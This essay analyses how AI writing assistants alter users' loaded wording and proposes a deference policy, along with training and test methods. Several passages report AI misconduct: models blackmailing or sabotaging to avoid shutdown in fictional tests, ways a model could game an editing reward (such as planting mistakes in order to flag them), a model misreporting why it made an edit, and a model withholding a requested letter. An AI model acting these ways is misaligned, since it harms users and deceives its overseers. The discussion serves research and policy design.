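Back-translation and Qwen2.5-7B changed similar amounts of text, but Qwen removed three times as much of the toxicity signal. So the loss depends on which words change as well as how many. Profanity and repeated punctuation are both strong clues to hostility, and Llama deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and deleted repeated punctuation from 84% of those that contained it.

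Qwen3-14B kept nearly everything when given the same request as Llama, which suggests that a polish needn't cause this loss. But it did so largely by changing less. When asked for a more professional tone, Qwen3-14B changed 29% of the tokens and kept only 60% of the toxicity signal. Llama kept at least 98% of every signal when asked to correct only grammar, spelling and punctuation. The simplest way to avoid the loss is to edit less, though that does little for a user who wants a thorough rewrite.

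Losing toxicity isn't always bad, either. Someone who asks for help with an abusive message may want the abuse removed. A housing officer probably cares more about distress, and Llama kept 86% of that signal. It made calm writers sound more distressed and raised the most distressed writers by less, so desperate tenants would stand out less. But in a simulation, the accuracy of ranking messages by distress barely fell as more senders polished their messages. The loss of emotional signals is therefore a weaker argument for keeping a tenant's exact words than it appears from the toxicity figures.

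The readers in this study were models, and people might pick up other clues. People might also learn to read polished messages differently, but a model retrained on polished text recovered only 39% of the lost accuracy on toxicity. Practice can't help readers tell a mild complaint from a furious one if an assistant has turned both into nearly the same sentence.

### When each choice is reasonable but the total is not

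Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off if everyone makes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenant gains 2 by polishing a letter. Each polished letter also makes the pile more uniform, so the officer finds it harder to see what is special about each case, and each of the forty tenants loses 0.1. A tenant who polishes gains 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 overall, so each has a reason to do it. If all forty do, each gains 2 but loses 40 × 0.1 = 4, which leaves them all worse off than if they had sent their own drafts.

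If the loss per letter were 0.02 instead, each tenant would lose only 0.8 and everyone would still be better off overall. The argument depends on the size of this loss, which these studies don't measure. They show that texts become more alike, but not that a council makes worse decisions as a result.

The same problem affects claims about public debate. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) warns that people who rely on the same models may meet similar accounts of the world, which could narrow what a society collectively knows. That is plausible, but public debate depends much more on varied arguments and experiences than on varied sentence lengths. Padmakumar and He's experiment is some evidence that arguments can converge, though it used an early model, which wrote about a third of the text.

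The rewriting studies mostly found changes in style. Van Nuenen's rewrites scored 0.84 to 0.90 for similarity of meaning to the originals, while random pairs of texts scored 0.22. But such scores can miss small shifts in stance, which would add to the collective harm if they spread through a social network.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of assistants, tasks and users. It is too early to assume that every kind of assistance has the same collective effect.

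None of these studies measured what happened to value-laden words in particular, but an assistant that neutralises them would reduce variety by design. One tenant may call the landlord a "slumlord" because of disrepair, another a "crook" because of dishonesty and a third a "bully" because of intimidation. If the assistant writes "landlord" in all three letters, the officer loses a quick way to see that the tenants have different problems. Replacing a landlord's "freeloaders" and "vandals" with "tenants" would likewise hide the difference between unpaid rent and damage.

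### Shared conventions and help for people who find writing hard

One argument for polishing is that shared conventions help people understand one another. An officer can deal with forty letters faster if each gives the address, the fault, the date and the remedy in the same order. This is a good argument for a common layout and standard spelling, but neither requires tenants to describe their landlord in the same words. A general polish also doesn't reliably limit itself to removing differences that hinder understanding. In the study of social signals, Llama removed about 95% of the variation in the model's toxicity readings that reflected how toxic the messages were, but only 11% of the rest. An editor trying to make the writers easier to understand would keep the variation that reflected toxicity and remove more of the rest.

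The stronger reply is that assistance helps people who write with difficulty. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, access to five ideas raised ratings of how well written the least creative writers' stories were by up to 26.6%, while the most creative writers gained little. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review of research on AI at work, AI can make workers' creative output more equal and more alike at the same time. Without assistance, a tenant with dyslexia or little English may not write to the council at all, and losing such tenants' letters would reduce variety far more than polishing them could.

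Some writers also have good reasons to hide clues about themselves. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that weaker clues can reduce the risk of surveillance and discrimination. A tenant may not want a letting agent to guess their age or nationality from an email, and a whistleblower may want a rewrite because it disguises their style.

These replies justify offering a full rewrite to anyone who wants one, but not giving one to a tenant who asked for a spelling check, since much of the help is available with less change to the writer's style. In Malik and Awan's tests on blogs, an ordinary grammar corrector reduced the program's success at naming authors by 15 percentage points, while the heavy AI rewrite reduced it by 66.5.

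Agarwal and colleagues suggest that assistants could ask users for samples of their writing and fit suggestions to each person's style. This could help writers sound less alike, but a tenant who finds writing hard may have few samples to offer, and may not want the assistant to copy their style.

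## How a deference policy can be written

A company that wants its assistant to keep "slumlord" in a tenant's letter should say so in its rules, because models often soften or slant text they were only asked to polish. The rule also has to cover words its writers never thought of, and requests where the assistant should replace the word.

### OpenAI's rule on changing a user's text

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has a rule that closely fits the tenant's letter. When a model translates, annotates or reformats a text, it should not change anything the user or developer hasn't asked it to change, but it can tell the user about other changes that seem needed.

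In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to add type labels to a short function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function has a bug that makes it return zero for any list of positive numbers. The model should add the labels, leave the bug alone and point it out below the code. It should also mention its only other change, from 0 to 0.0, which the labels required. An assistant that followed this example would correct the tenant's commas, leave "stole" in place and explain the legal risk below the letter. The comparison is imperfect because programmers want to know about bugs, but the tenant may think "stole" is the best word in the letter.

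OpenAI wanted the model to make the requested changes without comment if another program would receive the output. A newspaper whose publishing software sent letters to a model would therefore get edited text without flags, unless its developers asked for the flags separately.

The rule works well for a grammar check but less well for a request to "improve" the letter. Someone who asks for improvement wants some words changed but hasn't said which, so a model could replace "slumlord" and still seem to be doing what the user asked.

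A separate rule on neutral wording required models, by default, to take an objective point of view and to avoid subjective terms on controversial topics unless they were quoting or citing someone. This rule applied to presenting information, and models could still argue a side on request. One of OpenAI's examples uses loaded wording to do so. A user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" is outdated and harmful, and the approved answer calls it "so-called 'conversion therapy'", although the user hadn't written "so-called". A model allowed to add that word to an argument has little reason to delete it from the tenant's.

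OpenAI also gave an example of when to comment on a contested phrase. A user who has said they live in the United States asks, "Don't all lives matter?" The model agrees, then notes that people have used the phrase to reject the premise of Black Lives Matter. When someone asks a similar question in Korean, the model simply agrees. OpenAI explains that the note belongs only where context makes it relevant. The same principle would suit flags on a user's draft.

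### What changed in October 2026

The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec keeps objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America, users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, and style should now depend more on what users prefer, according to the changelog as reported in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026).

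A model may infer a user's preference about style but not about perspective, and "slumlord" involves both. If the model treats the word as style, it might start using it in its own answers, and if it treats the word as perspective, it might remove it from a redraft because the tenant never explicitly asked for a one-sided letter. The model can avoid most of this problem by treating the letter's wording separately from its own. The tenant's draft already shows which side the letter takes, so the model should keep to that side in the letter and stay objective in its answers.

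OpenAI now treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the document. It explains in its announcement that more capable models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. That judgment could help or hurt the tenant. A model that correctly interprets why the tenant wrote "stole" is less likely to replace the word, but a model that infers the tenant "really" wants the money back might conclude that a milder letter would work better. OpenAI warns against treating a guess about the user's eventual decision as the decision itself, which rules out acting on that conclusion without telling the tenant.

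The 2025 version included an example that fit less well with deference. A user who was angry about missing promotions asked for a resignation letter and planned to quit the next day. In the approved answer, the model reminded the user that they were saving for a home and suggested other options instead of writing the letter. OpenAI marked simply writing the letter as a violation, although it also told models to respect the user's decision once the user understood the concern. A writing assistant that copied this example might hold back the tenant's corrected letter until it had discussed the risks with them. It would do better to return the letter with a note about "stole".

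The new version has a section on context, such as memories and earlier conversations. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to the information it has about the user, silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request. The model can apply a preference for British spelling silently. But if it writes "slumlord" where the user's notes use "landlord", because of a stored memory that the user volunteers for a tenants' union, the user should know about the change.

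OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social norms. "Slumlord" may be normal in a tenants' newsletter and "freeloader" in a landlords' one, though neither would suit a letter to a judge. The default makes sense for drafts if the relevant norms are those of the intended readers, but applying the norms of polite conversation in general could lead an assistant to soften every complaint.

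It is less clear what happened to the rule on changing a user's text. In the release notes reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI lists new guidance on memory, oversight and side effects and says it adjusted some defaults, but it doesn't mention this rule. An explicit rule against unrequested changes is safer than relying on faithfulness to intent alone, because the model would then reliably keep "slumlord" only when it correctly guessed what the tenant wanted.

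The examples that go with such a rule matter too. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A useful example for a writing assistant would be a word like "stole", where the tenant's wishes conflict with the need to avoid legal risk.

### Anthropic's preference for neutral terms

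Anthropic's constitution relies more on character and less on rules of action than the Model Spec does, as Mowshowitz points out. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across political divides, and its default is for Claude to use neutral terms instead of loaded ones. Anthropic's guidance on political even-handedness similarly recommends neutral terminology "where possible".

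The rest of the guidance is about how Claude should discuss politics, which suggests that "where possible" doesn't cover the tenant's letter, even though it is always possible to write "landlord". For example, the guidance asks Claude not to volunteer political opinions and to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Claude could hardly make the best case for a pro-life campaign while refusing to use the campaign's name for itself. The constitution also asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and replacing "slumlord" during a grammar check would be too liberal.

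The preference is therefore better read as covering only what Claude says for itself. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding a sentence such as "In text that users will present as their own, keep their terms unless they ask for different ones."

Microsoft published its own AI rulebook in September 2026, according to Constantin. But how Microsoft and Google treat words in users' documents is easiest to see in their products, such as Word's optional inclusiveness checks and the suggestions that Google withdrew from Docs. Those features don't settle what a chatbot should do when someone asks it to polish a letter. The published instructions for xAI's Grok that researchers have tested covered a different task, explaining other people's posts.

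### When an operator imposes its own terms

OpenAI ranks developers above users, so a newspaper that builds an assistant on one of its models can impose house rules on wording. In the 2025 document, OpenAI said it gave developers broad latitude because it trusted that overly restrictive ones would be "less competitive in an open market". This argument is reasonable for newspapers, since a campaigner who objects to "anti-abortion" can write for someone else. It is weaker for a pupil whose school chose the software, and it doesn't work for a resident who has to use the council's only complaints form.

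OpenAI's examples differ on what the user should know about such rules. In one, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how many miles away the sun is. The model should say that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres, because OpenAI considers it misleading to leave out the conflict. In the other, a developer has told the model to oppose affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it says no and argues against it. OpenAI accepts that the user may not know about the developer's instruction.

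A house rule that changes "pro-life" to "anti-abortion" is more like the first example, because it overrides something the user chose. Hiding this change would also be worse than hiding the change of units, because anyone can see that an answer is in kilometres, but a campaigner may not notice one changed label in an article that will appear under their name.

An exception let the model apply instructions without telling the user if the developer had explicitly marked them as confidential. That may be sensible for a bank's fraud checks, but it is hard to justify for a style guide, whose effects every reader can see. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to tell users what it can't help with, though not necessarily why, whatever the operator has instructed, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

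When the assistant changes a word, it should name the word, the replacement and the rule. It could write, "The paper's style is 'anti-abortion', so I changed 'pro-life' in your second paragraph. I left 'pro-life' in the quotation." One note is enough even if the word appears nine times. A school's assistant should also explain the reason for the rule, because a pupil who sees only the corrected essay learns nothing about the word.

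OpenAI held ChatGPT to a stricter standard than other companies' apps. Where users expect objectivity, OpenAI barred third-party customisation of ChatGPT from introducing biases or omissions that could stop them from forming informed opinions. A rule acceptable in a newspaper's own app might therefore be unacceptable in a custom chatbot inside ChatGPT.

### When a government imposes its terms

In September 2026, an executive order told US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order didn't change the legal definition. When an official drafts an agency memo, the assistant can treat the order as a house rule, like a newspaper's, and follow it with a short note. It should still leave "artificial intelligence" in a quotation from a statute. If a member of the public writes to the agency to complain about "AI", the order is no reason to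 change the word, because the letter isn't the agency's.

An earlier order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", from July 2025, set two principles for the models that agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to put the principles into their contracts, to get basic documentation from vendors and to give users a way to report problems.

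The order's phrase "prompted by" supports a policy of deference. If an official's draft says "illegal alien" or "undocumented immigrant", the judgement comes from the official, so the assistant can leave either term alone. A hidden instruction to replace one term with the other would be much harder to defend under the order. A disclosed instruction might be acceptable, since the order allows vendors to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

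Some governments may go further and require changes by law. In its 2025 document, OpenAI said that if a local law made a model leave something out, each response had to tell the user what kind of information was missing and why. The model also had to identify anything the law had made it add. The same should apply to single words. If a law required a translator app to use an official name for a disputed territory, the app should mark the name as a legal requirement so that readers don't think the writer chose it.

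### Five questions in order

The policy below, which isn't any company's, combines these rules with the evidence on AI editing. An assistant would ask the five questions about each value-laden word. If two answers conflict, it would follow the later one, except that a house rule can't remove a warning about a false statement.

| Question | Default | When to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the request cover this word? | If not, keep it. If so, change it only as much as the request needs | The user names the word or asks for a different tone |
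| 2. Whose voice is the text in? | Keep judgements in the user's voice. In the assistant's voice, attribute them or use a plainer word | The user asks the assistant to argue a side, or established facts justify the strong word |
| 3. Does the word state a doubtful fact? | Keep it, and flag it if the flag is worth the interruption | The user has good evidence, so no flag is needed, or the claim is clearly false, so the assistant shouldn't help to make it |
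| 4. Does a house rule apply? | Follow it and tell the user | The word is in a quotation, the text isn't for the operator, or the rule would make the sentence false |
| 5. Would the word seriously harm someone? | If not, keep the result so far. If so, leave the word out, say so and do the rest | The writer is quoting, reporting, studying or reclaiming the word |

A deference policy should start with the scope of the request because that settles most cases. In a grammar check, the assistant can usually leave a value-laden word alone. When the scope is unclear, the assistant should choose the narrower reading, since users can ask for a bigger change but may never notice one they didn't want.

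The second question, whose voice the text is in, keeps the assistant from carrying the user's words into its own answers. If the assistant can't tell, it can assume that text pasted in for correction is in the user's voice. A request for a summary is more ambiguous, so the assistant may need to ask who will read it.

The third question comes after the second because a word can be both the user's own and false.

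House rules come fourth because an operator may have responsibilities the user doesn't share. For example, a newspaper can be sued over a letter it prints. The exception for false statements protects the user and the readers. If a newspaper requires "alleged" before every crime but a court has already convicted the landlord of theft, "alleged theft" would wrongly suggest the matter is still open.

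The fifth question, about serious harm, comes last so that neither the user nor the operator can overrule it. In 2025 OpenAI gave its ban on hateful content the highest level of authority for the same reason. In one of its examples, a user wants an advertisement for a roommate to include the words "No white people". The model explains that it can't include the racial exclusion, then writes the rest of the advertisement. In a similar example, a user asks for "No parents" and the model includes it. When the fifth question applies, the assistant should leave out as little as possible and tell the user what is missing, as the model does in the first example.

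But the same document's exception for correcting users' own text seems to have covered hateful content, so a model could have proofread a leaflet full of slurs. A spellchecker could fix the leaflet's spelling, but a good edit would also make it more persuasive, and a company loses little by refusing to provide one. Under the fifth question, the assistant would decline if the leaflet's purpose was to demean a group. It should be much slower to refuse when someone might be reclaiming a slur, because AI systems have done badly at recognising reclaimed slurs.

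### The tenant's letter under three requests

The next table applies the questions to all five marked words in the letter. In the first column of answers, the tenant asks a general assistant to fix the grammar. In the second, the tenant wants to send the letter to a newspaper and uses the newspaper's assistant, which has a house rule against unproven accusations of crime. In the third, a council officer asks for a neutral summary.

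| Word | "Fix the grammar" | "Make this suit the newspaper" | "Write a neutral summary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slumlord" | Keep | Keep, and suggest describing the disrepair | "The tenant calls the landlord a slumlord" |
| "stole" | Keep, and flag the legal risk | Change to "has not returned", and tell the tenant about the house rule | "accuses him of stealing the deposits" |
| "so-called" | Keep | Keep | "disputes that the council's measure is a reform" |
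| "handout" | Keep | Keep | "calls it a handout to developers" |
| "doubled" | Keep, and ask for the source | Keep, and ask for the figures and the years | "says that evictions doubled last year, but gives no source" |

The first two questions favour keeping "stole", because a grammar check doesn't cover it and the letter is in the tenant's voice. The third favours flagging it, because the tenant may be unable to prove dishonesty. There is no house rule, and the word isn't harmful enough to leave out when the accusation may well be true.

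At the newspaper, the answers to the first three questions are much the same, except that the request now covers anything that would make the letter unsuitable to print. The answer to the fourth question is therefore decisive, and the assistant changes the word and explains why. The tenant can then withdraw the letter or send proof of the theft. In the officer's summary, the assistant is speaking for itself, so it reports the accusation as the tenant's.

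"Slumlord" stays in the newspaper letter because a letters page exists to print opinions. The suggestion about disrepair would help readers, who haven't seen the flat. It could also help legally, since in England, for example, the defence of honest opinion requires a statement to indicate what the opinion is based on.

If the tenant asks for the neutral summary, perhaps to post on a residents' website, the text is in the tenant's own voice, so the assistant can write, "Our landlord has not returned our deposits."

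The landlord's letter should get the same treatment. "Wrecked" could imply deliberate damage, which can be a crime, so the general assistant should consider flagging it. If the newspaper's assistant applied its house rule to "stole" but not to an unproven claim that the tenants had deliberately smashed up the flat, the newspaper would be favouring one side while appearing only to follow house style.

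### When the council runs the complaints form

The questions sometimes lead to a bad answer. Suppose the council adds an assistant to its online complaints form, with a house rule that all text must use council policies' official names. The tenant pastes in the letter and asks only for a grammar check.

The first two questions favour keeping "so-called reform", because the request doesn't cover it and the letter is the tenant's. On the third, no fact is in doubt. But under the fourth, the assistant should change the phrase to "Housing Reform Programme" and tell the tenant. The fifth doesn't change this, since neither version seriously harms anyone. The tenant's complaint now calls the measure a reform, which is what the tenant was disputing. Telling the tenant about the change doesn't help much if the council accepts complaints only through this form.

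The council may have a decent reason for the rule, since staff can find complaints about a policy more easily if the complaints all use its official name. But the council could ask for the name in a separate box on the form and leave the letter alone.

OpenAI's rules could support either side. Developers rank above users, which favours the council. But in the "red-line principles" of its 2025 document, OpenAI said it would not allow people to use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz found those principles unchanged in the new version. A form that rewrote criticism of the council in thousands of complaints would arguably do this, even if each change looked like a harmless style edit. It is much less clear whether OpenAI would apply such a serious principle to one deleted "so-called".

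The best solution is to limit the fourth question so that operators may not reword criticism of themselves in messages that people send them. The council could then set the terms for its own staff and publications, but the tenant's "so-called reform" and the landlord's "so-called protections" would stay. The assistant could still refuse to pass on a slur against a housing officer, because the fifth question covers that.

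This limit would be too strict for some private operators. A newspaper that prints readers' letters may reasonably edit one that attacks the newspaper, as long as it shows the writer the changes, because it is responsible for what it prints and the writer can publish the original elsewhere. The limit matters most when the operator is a public body or the user has no other way to complain. A model usually can't tell from a letter whether either is the case, so the company that supplies the model should put the limit in its terms for operators as well as in its instructions to the model.

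## How a deference policy can be trained and tested

A company can put its policy on users' wording into a model's instructions, train the model on examples of the policy being applied, or reward the model during training for edits that follow it. It can also combine the three.

Instructions are the easiest option, because a company can change them in an afternoon and immediately see the effect on the tenant's letter. But studies by van Nuenen and by Röttger and colleagues found that asking a model to preserve a writer's voice or stance isn't enough, so an assistant could state the policy correctly and still replace "stole".

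### Examples generated from a written policy

A company can't write an example for every loaded word by hand, but it can have a model generate examples from the policy. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for a more dramatic problem. In fictional tests, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged a rival AI to reach a goal or avoid being shut down.

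The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations. Misconduct in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with an instruction that encouraged the model to consider its values, and removed the instruction before training. The best version reduced misconduct to about 3%. The model behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the second it was more likely to explain why.

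In a third set of conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice. Three million tokens of this set worked at least as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation examples.

Kutasov and colleagues made the advice examples by splitting Claude's constitution into sections and having a model invent a situation for each. The model drafted the user's message, revised it and wrote a reply. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit. Misconduct rose to 19% when this last step was skipped, but only to 2% when the user's message was left unrevised.

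The same procedure could work for editing. A model would generate a request and a draft for each rule in the deference policy, edit the draft, then check its edit against the rule. For example, the check might catch that the first edit had replaced "handout" with "payments". Drafts by real tenants and landlords would be better than generated ones, since a model may write an angry landlord as a caricature.

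The reasons for leaving a word alone are harder to include in editing examples, because a good proofread comes with little commentary and a model that learned to justify every word it kept would be tiresome. The closest equivalent to the advice examples might be a conversation in which a newspaper editor asks whether to change "deadbeat" in a landlord's letter, and the model explains why the choice belongs to the landlord. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that such conversations could improve the model's own edits, but they didn't test editing.

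### What raters reward

The third route, reinforcement learning, needs a score for each edit. Companies often get one by asking people to compare pairs of answers and training a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The assistant then learns to produce answers that the preference model scores highly.

People who rate edits are usually rating changes to a stranger's text. If an assistant changes a tenant's "stole our deposits" to "has not returned our deposits", raters who don't know that the landlord has admitted inventing the damage may reward the edit for sounding more professional, without noticing that it removes a justified accusation.

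An early experiment on rewriting gives some evidence of this. In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to rewrite rude, overheated or confusing arguments from online debates while preserving their content. The four versions they trained differed in how heavily the reward weighted appropriateness relative to similarity to the original.

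Fifteen paid raters judged rewrites of 225 arguments. They scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how well it preserved the meaning. They also compared rewrites in pairs, and the researchers calculated a ranking from these comparisons.

| Rewrite by | Meaning preserved | Fluency | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model rewarded only for appropriateness | 2.65 | 4.16 | 44.9% | 0.0% |
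| Model rewarded mostly for appropriateness | 2.96 | 3.77 | 29.3% | 1.8% |
| Model rewarded equally for both | 3.38 | 3.34 | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| Model rewarded mostly for similarity | 4.75 | 2.89 | 0.4% | 51.6% |
| Model with instructions only | 4.17 | 3.40 | 3.1% | 19.1% |
| Human writers | 3.48 | 3.82 | 19.6% | 11.1% |

Among the four trained models, the less a model preserved the author's meaning, the better it ranked. Training a model on these rankings would teach it to stray from the author's text.

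But the experiment doesn't show that raters would prefer an unfaithful proofread. The researchers had told them about appropriateness and asked them to consider it, and the most faithful model often left the rudeness in. The rewrites they liked were also more fluent. Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only the reader's point of view, and that changing people's writing without their agreement may be ethically doubtful.

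Asking writers to rate the edits would help, because they know what they meant. But it wouldn't be enough, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that people can be satisfied with an essay that sounds less like them. Preference models can also be poor judges of unfamiliar situations. When Kutasov and colleagues used one to select their training examples, the results were worse than when they only removed examples of misconduct.

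### A reward for faithful editing, and how to game it

Ziegenbein and colleagues' reward had two main parts:

reward = *α* × similarity + (1 − *α*) × appropriateness

Existing models supplied both scores, and *α* set the balance between them. A further penalty discouraged large departures from the model's starting behaviour. An automatic classifier judged 83% of the rewrites appropriate with *α* at 0.5, but only 37% with *α* at 0.6.

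A reward for editing under a deference policy would need more parts. One possible version is:

*R* = *Q* − *a*|*β*| − *bE* + *cF*

*Q* is a quality rating from 0 to 10, *β* is the stance drift, *E* is the number of edits outside the scope of the request and *F* is the number of useful flags. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each part counts. Using the absolute value of *β* penalizes drift in either direction.

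Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 10, *b* is 0.2 and *c* is 1. A careful proofread of the tenant's letter gets a quality rating of 6, causes no drift, stays within scope and includes one useful flag, so its reward is 6 + 1 = 7. A full rewrite gets a 9 for quality, but causes a drift of 0.05 and makes four edits that the tenant didn't ask for. Its reward is 9 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 7.7, so the model learns to rewrite. Raising *b* to 0.5 reduces the rewrite's reward to 6.5, which is lower than the proofread's 7.

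A high *b* can also train the model to leave spelling errors uncorrected. If the program that counts edits wrongly counts three spelling corrections as changes of wording, the model loses 1.5 for making them. It would then score higher by leaving the errors in, unless correcting them raised the quality rating by more than 1.5.

Even with sensible weights, a model could raise each part of its score without serving the tenant.

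| Part of the reward | How a model could game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Write the smooth, formal prose that raters like, whoever the author is | Have authors rate edits to their own texts |
| Stance drift | Soften "stole" but add "disgraceful" elsewhere, so that the overall score stays the same | Compare the two versions claim by claim as well |
| Edits outside scope | Make one damaging change, such as "will" to "may", instead of several harmless ones | Count changes of meaning more heavily |
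| Useful flags | Introduce a mistake and then flag it, or flag something obvious in every letter | Count only problems in the original draft, and subtract the cost of each interruption |

A model can learn to exploit a flaw in its scoring without intending to, because reinforcement learning makes any edit that scored well more likely. In Ziegenbein and colleagues' experiment, the classifier rated 96% of the appropriateness-only model's rewrites acceptable, compared with 77% of the human ones. Human raters found a much smaller difference, scoring the model's rewrites 3.77 out of 5 for appropriateness and the human ones 3.60. Part of the model's lead may have come from features that raised the classifier's score but that people hardly noticed.

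Some of these rewrites also reversed or neutralised the writer's stance. Raters commented that the model occasionally changed a single word, such as "not" to "is", or added counterarguments and concluded that every point of view was relevant. Ziegenbein and colleagues think short arguments are at particular risk because the model has less text to work with. That concern would apply to the tenant's letter, which is about twenty words long.

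### Whether the training carries over to other drafts

A company can train on only some disputes, so it needs to know whether a model that learns to keep "slumlord" will also keep "pro-life". Kutasov and colleagues found that the kind of training affects whether a model applies what it learned to new cases. Training on examples that closely resembled their tests reduced misconduct in those tests but didn't improve the model's results in separate audits. So a model trained on hundreds of letters about landlords might pass a test about landlords and still soften a leaflet about abortion.

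Broader material carried over better. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the material wasn't written to target blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Variety also helped. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat conversations made behaviour in the tests improve slightly faster, even though the tools were useless for the task. A company could likewise vary its editing examples by language, kind of document and app.

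Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less optimistic seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' report. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that worked best on one group of problems.

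Editing may be a harder case than blackmail. A model can recognise blackmail as a moral choice, but changing "handout" to "payments" looks like ordinary polishing, so the model may never apply the values it learned from stories about honourable AIs. Until someone tests this, a company should assume that training on one dispute corrects the model's edits only on that dispute.

A test of the policy also shouldn't rely on the model's own account of its edits. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model could write that it changed "stole" for clarity when something else prompted the change. Comparing the letter before and after the edits is a better check.

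### What existing tests cover

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's test used pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposing sides, such as asking for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and for one in favour of the Republicans'. A model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged other views and whether either was a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness.

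OpenAI's October 2025 test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to highly charged. OpenAI checked the answers for five faults, including personal political opinions, one-sided coverage and amplifying the user's slant. It reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias.

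Those models are now several generations old, and the later summaries are less specific. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed similarly to earlier models on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, describes results in these areas as mixed compared with Mythos 5. That summary is too broad to show whether the newer models treat landlords more fairly.

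Both companies' bias tests graded text that the model wrote itself. An assistant could write equally good essays for both parties and still delete "deadbeat" from a landlord's letter while leaving "slumlord" in a tenant's.

Other tests check whether models follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a set of difficult prompts for testing each principle in the Model Spec. OpenAI's models followed the principles significantly better than its best system from nine months earlier, though the company said changes to the rules might explain some of the improvement. OpenAI made the prompts public, so outsiders can repeat the test, but developers can also train on it.

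In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) did this for several companies at once. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had GPT-4.1 generate 20 prompts for each, 2,360 in total. They gave the prompts to 16 models from six developers and used language models to judge whether each answer followed its statement.

Their main measure is how well a company's model follows the company's rules, as judged by the company's own model. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64, where 1 means every answer complied. The researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so the scores don't show how often the models comply in everyday use. The companies' rules also differ, so a company with easier rules could score higher.

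The judges sometimes took a rule too literally. One OpenAI rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice, with a disclaimer that they lacked expertise. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked this as a violation, although the instructions could save a life. A judge that applied "keep the user's words" just as literally might penalise an assistant for correcting "there deposits" to "their deposits".

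Ahmed and colleagues' detailed analysis covers topics such as optimism, refusals and emergencies, but not edits to a user's draft. Their method would still suit a deference policy if proofreaders checked a sample of the judges' decisions.

### A test set of mirrored letters

A test of deference should begin with mirrored pairs. The landlord's counterpart to the tenant's letter might be:

> Our deadbeat tenants stole from us. The council's so-called reform is a handout to freeloaders, and arrears doubled last year.

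Each of the five marked words in the tenant's letter has a counterpart in the landlord's, such as "deadbeat" for "slumlord", but the match isn't exact. The landlord calls the people who benefit from the reform "freeloaders", while the tenant calls them "developers", which is not an insult. An assistant that softened only the landlord's letter might be reacting to this extra insult, not to the landlord's side of the dispute. Changing "developers" to "profiteers" would make the pair fairer. "Stole our deposits" is also more specific than "stole from us", so the landlord's letter should say what the tenants took.

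Test designers are likely to overlook such differences when they share one side's assumptions, so people from both sides should rate how harsh each letter is before anyone uses it. The designers should then revise any pair whose ratings differ much. The set also needs to cover many disputes besides housing. One pair could be leaflets by a pro-life campaign and an abortion clinic, and another could be letters to a legislator for and against deporting "illegal aliens".

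An assistant that never changed anything would do well on these texts, so the set also needs some that call for a change. In one, the tenant could ask for a calmer letter. In another, the tenant's notes could show that evictions fell, which would make "doubled" false. A few letters with no loaded words would show whether the assistant adds any.

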